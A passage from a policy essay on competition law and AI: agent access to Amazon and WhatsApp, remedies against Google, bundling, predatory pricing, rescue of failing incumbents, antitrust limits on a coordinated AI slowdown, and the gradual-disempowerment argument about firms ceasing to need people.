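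The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August. It reasoned that the Act punishes a person who accesses a computer without permission, and that the person accessing Amazon is the user, because the assistant is a tool. Perplexity's own servers never contacted Amazon's. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminals. On 10 September it rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

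The court limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" in this law and on these facts, so the ruling does not give agents a right to access online shops (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The result might differ for an agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts Amazon directly. The court also left Amazon free to regulate its users through its terms of service. Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. LinkedIn lost an appeal under the same law against hiQ, which had copied public profiles, but later won $500,000 and a permanent injunction for breach of its user agreement.

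Amazon can also block agents by technical means. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 21 September Amazon had blocked Meta's Muse from its store. Amazon had also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that was contradicted by data from its own servers. If the statement was false and concerned how the servers communicate, it could undermine the ruling, which depended on that point.

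Perplexity would need competition law to force Amazon to admit its agent, and in the United States it would probably lose because Amazon never agreed to let the agent in. Amazon also has legitimate reasons for caution, because an agent might order the wrong product or expose a customer's account. An EU authority would first have to show that Amazon is dominant in some market, then decide whether a shop open to every customer counts as a platform built for other companies' agents.

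### Bundling, and the remedies against Google

An incumbent can also give its own AI product an advantage without blocking competing products. It can install the product on every device, add it to software that customers already buy, or put it at the top of a results page.

In August 2024 US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. By the time the court considered remedies, Google could have used similar contracts to spread its Gemini assistant. Mehta's September 2025 decision therefore covered AI products too, although the case had not established a monopoly in AI.

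Under the decision, Google may not sign exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. It may not require phone makers to install Gemini as a condition of getting the Play Store, its app store. It also has to share some of its search index and data on users' searches with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome or to ban payments for default placement, partly because AI companies had the money and technology to compete for such deals. The detailed judgment that followed in December limited default contracts to one year. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department filed its own appeal in February.

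A phone maker can therefore sell the best position on its phones to Google or a rival, but Google cannot buy every position for years ahead. This limit helps OpenAI more than a ten-person start-up, which could not outbid Google to be the default.

The EU has more experience with bundles in office software. Microsoft began including Teams, its chat and video-call program, in its office suites in 2017. Slack complained in 2020, and Salesforce bought Slack in 2021. Only in September 2025 did Microsoft make binding commitments to sell cheaper suites without Teams and to make it easier for customers to move their data.

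Meta AI raises the same issue. Italy's investigation began with Meta's decision to build the assistant into WhatsApp and only later expanded to cover the ban on rivals, according to *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* (escadas). The authority could win on tying even if it loses on access. To do so, it would have to show that WhatsApp and the assistant are separate products, which gets harder as people come to expect an assistant in every app.

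### Customers' records

EU law gives customers who change supplier several ways to take their records with them. Individuals can ask any company for a copy of the personal data they have provided to it. Since September 2025 the Data Act has required providers of cloud computing and online software to help customers move to a competitor, and from 12 January 2027 providers may not charge for switching. The United States has no such general rule for business software.

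These rights help a customer who wants to leave more than one who wants to keep the old software and use another company's AI with it. In 2025 Salesforce changed the terms of Slack so that outside AI companies could no longer copy customers' messages in bulk and index them for search. A customer could still export its own messages, but an AI assistant working from an export can't answer questions about messages sent after it was made.

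Data rights also don't cover most of what the supplier has learned. A client who leaves an accounting firm can take its tax returns, but not the thousands of corrections used to train the firm's software to prepare them. A start-up can therefore win the client and still have worse software. Forcing incumbents to share those corrections would help start-ups more, but it would also give incumbents less reason to collect them.

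### Selling below cost

AI companies often sell at a loss, and an incumbent could use low prices to drive out an entrant. In the running example, suppose the incumbent cuts its price to 50. The entrant's unit cost is also 50, so it can't make a profit and leaves. The incumbent loses 10 on each of the 50 units it sells, or 500 in total, and gives up the 100 it would have earned by competing normally. Once it is alone again, it earns 400 per period instead of 100, so it recovers the 600 in two periods if nobody else enters.

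Consumer surplus rises from 450 to 1,250 during the price cut, then falls to 200 when the price returns to 80. Customers gain 800 once and then lose 250 in every later period, so they are worse off overall from the fourth period after the cut.

An American court would require proof that the incumbent could recover its loss. If another start-up can rent the same AI and enter as soon as the price rises, the incumbent will never recover it, and customers will have had a period of low prices. EU law doesn't require this proof. If the incumbent is dominant, its price of 50 is presumed abusive because it is below its unit cost of 60. The American test seems better suited to routine AI services, where entry is cheap, and the EU test to markets where the need for a licence or scarce data would keep the next entrant out.

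The calculation is less obvious when an incumbent adds AI to a product it already sells. Suppose a company charges $30 a month for an office suite, $10 for an AI assistant and $32 for both. Some American courts would take the whole discount of $8 off the assistant's price:

10 − 8 = 2

If the assistant costs $4 to provide, its effective price is below cost, and an equally efficient rival that sells only an assistant couldn't match it. If the company charged $35 for both, the effective price would be $5, which is above cost, and the bundle would pass. If the company stops selling the suite without the assistant, there is no separate suite price to compare, and the case becomes a tying case. Giving the assistant away is not a defence. In 2004 the EU ruled against Microsoft for including a free media player in Windows, although people could download other players free of charge.

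#### When an entrant loses money on purpose

An entrant with lower costs has little need to price below its own cost. If the firms in the example compete on price, the entrant can take the whole market by charging just under 60. This is legal because the price is still above the entrant's cost.

The more troubling case is an entrant whose costs look low only because investors subsidize them. Suppose its true unit cost is 75 but investors pay 25 of that, so it behaves like the entrant with a unit cost of 50. It sells 20 units at 70, and the investors lose 5 on each. The incumbent still loses three quarters of its profit and may leave. If it leaves and the subsidy then ends, the entrant charges 87.5, more than customers paid before it arrived, and a less productive firm has replaced a more productive one.

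EU law allows the entrant to do this while it is small. But once it holds two thirds of sales, an authority could presume that it is dominant, and a price of 70 would be below its unit cost. In the United States, the incumbent would have to show that the entrant was likely to gain a monopoly and recover its losses. That would be difficult because any firm with a unit cost of 60 could re-enter the market when the price reached 87.5.

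Matthew Wansley and Samuel Weinstein argue in *Venture Predation* (2023) that this test overlooks how start-up investors make money. Founders and early backers can profit from low prices by selling their shares to later investors who expect a monopoly, even if the monopoly never arrives and the later investors lose everything. Investors might therefore fund the losses from these low prices, but customers suffer lasting harm only if the incumbents the start-up drives out don't come back.

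It is hard to tell which AI companies sell below cost in the legal sense. Courts usually compare prices with the costs that vary with sales, such as the computing needed to answer each request, whereas training a model is mostly a fixed cost. A developer can therefore lose billions of dollars a year while charging more than its variable cost. An application company that pays a developer for every request has less room to cut prices before it sells below cost in this sense, because nearly all of that bill is a variable cost.

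### Duties that apply before any abuse

Under the Digital Markets Act, the European Commission does not have to prove dominance and harmful effects in each case. A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it is very large and one of its services listed in the Act has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Gatekeepers must follow a fixed list of duties. The listed services include search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants, but the 2022 Act has no category for AI models.

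The Act applies to AI most easily through older products. On 16 July 2026 the Commission told Google how to give competing AI assistants the same access to Android's features that its own assistant has, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of the changes. For a small developer, access to these features could matter more than permission to install an app, because an assistant that can't read the screen or act in other apps can do much less than Google's Gemini.

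A fixed list of duties also has gaps. Meta is a gatekeeper for WhatsApp, but its duty to open WhatsApp covers rival messaging services, not AI assistants that use the business interface. According to Steptoe, this is why the Commission had to use Article 102 instead.

Britain's regime is more flexible than the EU's. Its Competition and Markets Authority can give "strategic market status" to a company that has substantial, entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in a particular digital activity. The authority then writes rules for that company. In October 2025 it gave Google this status in general search. The designation covers the AI-written answers in search results but not the separate Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the authority proposed letting publishers keep their work out of those answers without disappearing from ordinary search results. Rules written for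 one company can follow changes in technology more closely than the EU's list, but the authority has to investigate before it can impose any.

Neither regime does much to help a payroll start-up whose main obstacle is an incumbent payroll company. Both apply only to a few very large firms, and most incumbents that AI could displace are far too small to be covered.

### Whether to act early

Ordinary competition cases take so long that most AI start-ups would run out of money well before one ended. The American government sued Google over search in October 2020 and got its first decision on remedies almost five years later. The EU opened its case on Google's shopping results in 2010 and won the final appeal in 2024.

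Ribera argues that authorities acted too slowly in earlier digital markets, and that dominant firms became too entrenched to challenge. Fiona Scott Morton has long taken a similar view. In 2019 she led a panel of economists and lawyers at the University of Chicago that recommended a specialist regulator for digital markets. Bologa reports that Gail Slater, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division until early 2026, worries that a dominant cloud company could favour its own AI through pricing, bundling or better access to computing.

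The case for waiting rests on an argument from Frank Easterbrook's *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984). If a court wrongly tolerates a monopoly, high prices attract entrants that eventually correct the mistake. Nothing similar corrects a wrongful ban on a useful practice, because other firms avoid the practice too. Dirk Auer and Geoffrey Manne of the International Center for Law and Economics, a research group sceptical of most intervention, apply this argument to AI in *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (2024). They point out that many officials had expected the companies with the most data to dominate AI, yet OpenAI launched the first hugely popular chatbot. Tucker's example of the browser menu, a feared bottleneck that soon vanished, also supports waiting. Google's later success with Gemini, which it can put on Android phones and in search results, better fits the case for acting early.

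The running example shows what they disagree about. Suppose an incumbent changes its terms, and there is a probability p that the change keeps the entrant out. If it does, customers pay 80 instead of 70 and lose 250 a year. Suppose that an unnecessary order to restore access would cost customers 100 a year, perhaps because the incumbent delays new features, and that the full case takes four years. If competition recovers as soon as the case ends, an early order is better on average when

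p × 4 × 250 > (1 − p) × 4 × 100

which means a probability above about 29 per cent. If the entrant would stay out for six more years even after the authority won, the loss lasts ten years and the threshold falls to about 14 per cent. If an unnecessary order costs customers 1,000 a year instead of 100, it rises to about 62 per cent.

Evidence on how long exclusion lasts is mixed. Egan and colleagues found that the main AI services keep fewer than half of their paying customers from one year to the next, which suggests that an excluded chatbot could win users back. But Google's defaults kept most people on its search engine for years, even though changing them took only a few clicks.

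There is better evidence that regulation can do harm. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared after the EU's privacy law took effect, and that launches of new apps fell by half. But that law applied to developers of all sizes, whereas the Digital Markets Act places its duties on gatekeepers. In a closer example, Apple held back several new features in the EU in 2024, including its AI tools, and blamed the Act, though it had an interest in making the Act look harmful. The AI tools arrived the following spring, some months late.

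The WhatsApp case could provide much better evidence on both points. Meta's ban and fees kept many assistants off the service for several months, but Italy had ordered Meta to suspend the ban before it took effect. If Luzia and similar services lost users elsewhere in Europe but not in Italy, and didn't recover after June, that would support acting early. If their users simply moved to the services' own apps, or came back within weeks, the Commission could have waited for a full decision. The case for intervening would also be weaker if it reduced investment, which might show up as Meta releasing new WhatsApp features later in Europe than elsewhere, or other companies no longer opening their platforms to outside developers.

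## What policy can do when existing firms fail

Merger control and access rules help entrants reach customers, but they do nothing for an incumbent that loses its customers to a cheaper rival. The incumbent's owners, staff and clients may ask the government to step in. The case for doing so depends partly on whether the displacement leaves society better off.

### Entry that costs more than it adds

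Total surplus is what customers and firms gain together. In the running example, it is 600 while the incumbent is alone: 200 for customers and 400 for the incumbent. Once the entrant arrives, customers gain 450, the incumbent earns 100 and the entrant earns 400, for a total of 950. Before the cost of entry, the entrant therefore adds 350 to total surplus but earns 400. If founders spend 380 on entering, they make a profit of 20 and society loses 30. Founders can profit from entry that leaves society worse off whenever entering costs between 350 and 400.

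The gap of 50 arises because the incumbent loses 300 and customers gain only 250. N. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston called this business stealing in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986). They showed that when firms sell identical products above marginal cost, and each newcomer causes the others to sell less, free entry generally brings in too many firms. The earlier market with a unit cost of 60 and a fixed cost of 100 had room for three firms. The third firm breaks even, but its entry lowers total surplus after fixed costs from about 511 to 450.

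Product variety can reverse this result. Some sole traders who used to struggle with a spreadsheet may value an AI bookkeeper at far more than its price, and the entrant that sells it earns nothing from that extra value.

Learning can also reverse this result. If the incumbent copies the entrant and cuts its own unit cost to 50, total surplus rises to about 1,111. If reorganising costs the incumbent 100, entry adds about 411 after that cost, but the entrant earns only 278. Founders who need 300 to start would stay out if they expected the incumbent to copy them, although society would gain from their entry. Rivals can copy much of what AI-native service firms do, so this effect may well outweigh business stealing in their markets, but nobody has measured either effect.

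### Selling a failing firm to its rival

A struggling incumbent may try to sell itself to the firm that is beating it. Authorities would normally block a sale that creates a monopoly, but the failing-firm defence allows some of these deals. Under the 2023 American guidelines, the companies must show that the target faces a grave probability of failure, that it has little prospect of reorganising in bankruptcy, and that it has searched in good faith for a less harmful buyer and found none. Under the European Commission's current guidelines, the criteria are whether financial trouble would soon force the firm out, whether a less harmful buyer exists, and whether the firm's assets would inevitably leave the market without the merger.

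The failing-firm defence makes sense if the incumbent in the example has avoidable fixed costs of 120. It would then lose 20 a period against the entrant and eventually close. Customers would end up paying 75 whether or not the entrant bought it.

The search for another buyer matters because the rival will usually offer more. An outsider that could cut the incumbent's unit cost to 50 would earn 278 before fixed costs of 120, so it would pay at most 158. The entrant would pay up to 347 to prevent that purchase, because it earns 625 alone and 278 against an efficient competitor. The American guidelines deal with this by counting any offer above what the assets are worth outside the market as a reasonable alternative, even if the rival has offered twice as much.

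Authorities can also misjudge whether a firm is failing. In April 2020 Britain's competition authority provisionally accepted that the food delivery company Deliveroo would collapse without an investment led by Amazon. Deliveroo's business recovered within weeks. The authority then dropped that finding and cleared the deal on other grounds. Share prices are a poor guide too, as the fall and recovery of software stocks in 2026 showed.

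A wave of failures caused by AI would make these mistakes more likely, because one firm's failure can make another profitable. Suppose two incumbents face the entrant, each with a unit cost of 60 and avoidable fixed costs of 70. At a price of 67.5, each incumbent earns about 56 before fixed costs and so loses money. If one closes, the other earns 100 before fixed costs and makes a profit of 30. An authority that accepted both firms' defences in the same month would let the entrant buy both and charge 75. If it approved one sale and then reassessed the other firm, that firm would be profitable and the price would be 70.

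Governments under pressure may approve a rescue merger without waiting for a further competition review. During the 2008 banking crisis, the British government let Lloyds TSB buy the failing mortgage lender HBOS, although the Office of Fair Trading had warned that the deal could harm competition. Lloyds later had to sell hundreds of branches to satisfy the European Commission.

### Rescue aid and zombie firms

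A subsidy can keep the incumbent in business without a merger. In the example, 20 a period would be enough, and customers would gain 137.5 because the price would stay at 70 instead of rising to 75. But the entrant would earn 400 instead of 625. Society would lose 107.5 a period, mainly because the incumbent would keep paying fixed costs of 120 to produce what the entrant can make more cheaply. Founders who need to earn 500 to make entry worthwhile would also stay away if they expected a rescue.

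Lenient banks can have the same effect as a subsidy. Economists call a firm a "zombie" if it survives only because its lenders avoid admitting a loss. In *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (2008), Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap estimated that about 30 per cent of Japan's listed firms depended on bank support by the early 2000s, after the country's property crash. Healthy firms in industries with many zombies invested less and hired fewer people than healthy firms in other industries. *The Walking Dead?* (2017), by Müge Adalet McGowan, Dan Andrews and Valentine Millot, found a similar pattern across rich countries, with young firms suffering most.

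Zombies may not cause all of this pattern, since a bad year for an industry both creates zombies and hurts healthy firms. In *Credit Misallocation During the European Financial Crisis* (2022), Fabiano Schivardi, Enrico Sette and Guido Tabellini used Italian loan records to separate the effect of zombies from that of the downturn. They found that weak banks kept lending to weak firms, but that this did little damage to healthy ones. The harm to rivals is therefore less certain than the Japanese study suggests, and it probably depends on how much they need the staff, customers or credit that the zombie holds.

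Lending to a firm that is reorganising is different, because the firm may soon be able to repay. In the earlier example of a productivity dip, the incumbent earned 44 before fixed costs in its first year and 278 a year after that. With fixed costs of 120, it would lose 76 in the first year and then make 158 a year, so it could repay a loan of 76 within six months of finishing the reorganisation. Private lenders should be willing to make that loan if they believe the plan. A government that lends because they refuse is assuming that it understands the business better than they do.

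The design of rescue rules can also favour incumbents. The European Commission's 2014 guidelines barred governments from rescuing firms in their first three years, and many AI-native firms are that young. The guidelines did limit repeated bailouts by generally allowing each firm only one rescue in ten years.

### Licences

Licensing protects clients when they cannot judge a service before it harms them and cannot easily get compensation afterwards. A business owner, for example, may not discover a bad tax return until an audit three years later. Where clients can judge quality for themselves, a licence mostly limits supply. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020), Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and colleagues examined an American website for hiring tradespeople. Customers paid attention to prices and reviews but hardly to licences. Stricter licensing was associated with higher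 prices but no measurable gain in customer satisfaction.

Who writes the rules also matters. Practising dentists controlled North Carolina's dental board, which ordered beauty salons to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that such a board can face an antitrust case unless the state actively supervises it. A board of accountants that banned AI tax services without that supervision could face one too.

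In 2025 England's Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised an AI-native law firm, Garfield AI, whose software helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its reminder letters start at £2. The software is not allowed to suggest case law, because language models sometimes invent it. It needs the client's approval for each step, and named solicitors are responsible for its mistakes. These conditions address specific risks to clients without requiring a solicitor to write every letter. Such a requirement would have kept the price near that of an ordinary law firm, and many small debts would not have been worth pursuing.

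### Keeping services running

An existing firm's failure can hurt people who never chose to use that firm. When the American payroll company MyPayrollHR collapsed in 2019, some of its clients' employees saw wages disappear from their bank accounts. Fraud caused that collapse, but a payroll company that AI had made unprofitable could cause similar confusion if it closed suddenly.

Governments can keep a failed firm's service running without rescuing the firm. When the energy supplier Bulb failed in 2021, the British government paid an administrator to go on supplying its roughly 1.5 million customers until another company, Octopus Energy, took them over. Bulb's owners still lost their business. When a software supplier fails, preparation by its clients matters more than government money. EU law requires banks to plan how they would leave a critical technology supplier, and clients of any payroll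 company could ask for regular copies of their records. Such planning makes it easier to let an incumbent fail. It also helps AI-native firms win cautious clients, who might otherwise avoid a supplier that could be gone in two years.

### Agreements to slow the transition

Firms that find the change too fast might agree to slow it down. Suppose two incumbents each have a unit cost of 60 and can cut it to 50 by spending 150 on reorganisation. Each gains by switching, because its profit before paying the 150 rises by 222 if the other keeps the old method and by 178 if the other switches. Once both have switched, each earns 128 after paying for the reorganisation, whereas each would earn 178 if they agreed to keep the old method. The agreement would gain them 100 between them and lose their customers 200, because the price would be 73.3 instead of 66.7.

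Competition law treats such agreements harshly for this reason, even when they don't fix prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. American courts reject the defence that competition itself is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that bidding on price would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court refused to weigh safety against competition.

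AI developers ran into these rules in 2026. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had called for. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day, though OpenAI's Sam Altman said the companies need not wait for an exemption. Six days later, subscribers to the four companies' chatbots sued them, arguing that an agreement to slow down would make their subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers did not object to any company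 slowing down alone.

The US administration was hostile to AI companies' requests for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, but President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation. By October the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which uses business slang for building lasting protection against competitors.

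*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In September, however, Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

Ferguson's suspicion has some economic basis. If four developers slowed down alone, others would catch up and take customers from them. The four could profit from a joint slowdown only if something also held back the others, and regulation that small developers cannot afford would do that. But the companies also have an honest reason to want rules that bind everyone, because a slowdown that others can ignore does little for safety.

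Antitrust specialists mostly oppose a special exemption. Most of those consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department states whether it would challenge a particular plan. According to Just Security, such letters often take months, which is slow for an urgent risk. A Lawfare article argues that fear of an antitrust case can deter cautious companies even from lawful cooperation, and suggests that Congress could copy the existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks.

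These proposals suit some kinds of cooperation much better than others. Companies can probably share safety test results under existing law, and guidance would reassure them. But an agreement on when to release a model restricts what customers can buy, and after the engineers' case a good motive would be a weak defence. A coordinated slowdown in releases would therefore need a statute or direct regulation. Companies may lawfully ask for regulation together, and the subscribers suing them accept this.

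### If firms stop needing people

Competition authorities look for harm in one market at a time, mostly in prices, quality and choice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a harm that could build up even if authorities found no such problems in any single market.

One argument starts from the premise that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. People vote and choose what to buy, but firms also depend on their work, and wages pay for much of what firms sell. The second premise is that AI could do nearly all mental work better or more cheaply than people. Competition would then push firms to use AI and let it make decisions, because firms that insisted on close human oversight would fall behind.

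As firms came to need people less, people would lose influence over them. Strikes would stop working, and households with less income would matter less as customers. Kulveit and colleagues add that losing influence in one area weakens people's influence in others. For example, firms could spend AI profits on lobbying, and a government that relied on taxes from AI could neglect its citizens, as some oil-rich states do. Either of two outcomes could follow without an AI system planning it. In the milder one, people stay comfortable but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the worse one, they cannot afford land, energy or food because automated firms outbid them.

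Each step toward the fully automated firms Patel imagines could look like the running example, in which the price falls from 80 to 70 and a competition authority has no reason to object.

Kulveit and colleagues say that labour's share of American output has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, but Autor and colleagues documented a fall as sales moved to firms that spend less on wages. This shift resembles the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues fear, but the fall was gradual and people still did nearly all the work.

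Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as if it developed by itself, and that they include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that slows the process, such as protest, political conflict and people's reactions to what they expect to happen. The events of autumn 2026 support both sides. People reacted in the courts and in Congress long before firms could do without people. But in July, staff at the leading developers had signed a statement saying that competition pressed the developers not to slow down alone, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict.

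*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, offers the more practical reply that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI, and that governments can share out the gains through tax credits or a basic income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that sharing the gains this way makes people depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. The two sides therefore disagree about whether votes still constrain governments once voters no longer supply most of the taxes, soldiers and officials. Oil states are an imperfect guide because many were not democracies when the oil money arrived, though Norway was and has remained one.

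People might also keep what they care about without running the firms that provide it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that control over outcomes does not require direct control over AI systems. A pensioner, for instance, can live on dividends from companies that other people manage. This works as long as courts enforce the pensioner's claim, so it still depends on the state.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. This would give policymakers more time to respond, but employment figures could be falsely reassuring, because people in the winning teams would have little influence if they simply approved what the software proposed.

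### Taxes, ownership and support for workers

Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenues progressively, limiting what AI systems may own, and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, because firms would have reason to evade them and countries that refused to adopt them might grow faster.

The design of a tax matters even to people who reject the larger argument. A tax of 10 on each unit the entrant sells would raise the price and remove the entrant's cost advantage, just as a usage fee of 10 did. A tax on the entrant's profit would leave the price at 70, as long as the tax was low enough that founders would still enter.

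Existing taxes may instead encourage wasteful entry. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25 per cent or more and equipment and software at about 5 per cent. Suppose 10 of the incumbent's unit cost of 60 is tax on wages. The real cost of production is then 50 for both firms. If we count the lost tax revenue, entry adds only 250 to total surplus, while the entrant still earns 400. Wasteful entry is then possible whenever the cost of entry is between 250 and 400, rather than only between 350 and 400. Taxing labour and software more equally would reduce that waste whether or not AI threatens human influence.

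Wider ownership would give people an income that doesn't depend on their work. Alaska puts part of its oil revenue into a public fund and pays residents a yearly dividend, and a government could do the same with shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership alone would preserve people's influence. They cite English landowners, who held most of the country's wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to manufacturers.

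Support for workers addresses a more immediate problem, since displaced staff can push down wages in the jobs they move to. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone takes a new job at lower pay. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied an American scheme for workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade. Those just old enough to qualify returned to work sooner and earned more over the next four years than those slightly too young. A similar scheme could help a payroll clerk whose employer closes next year, as long as other employers are still hiring.
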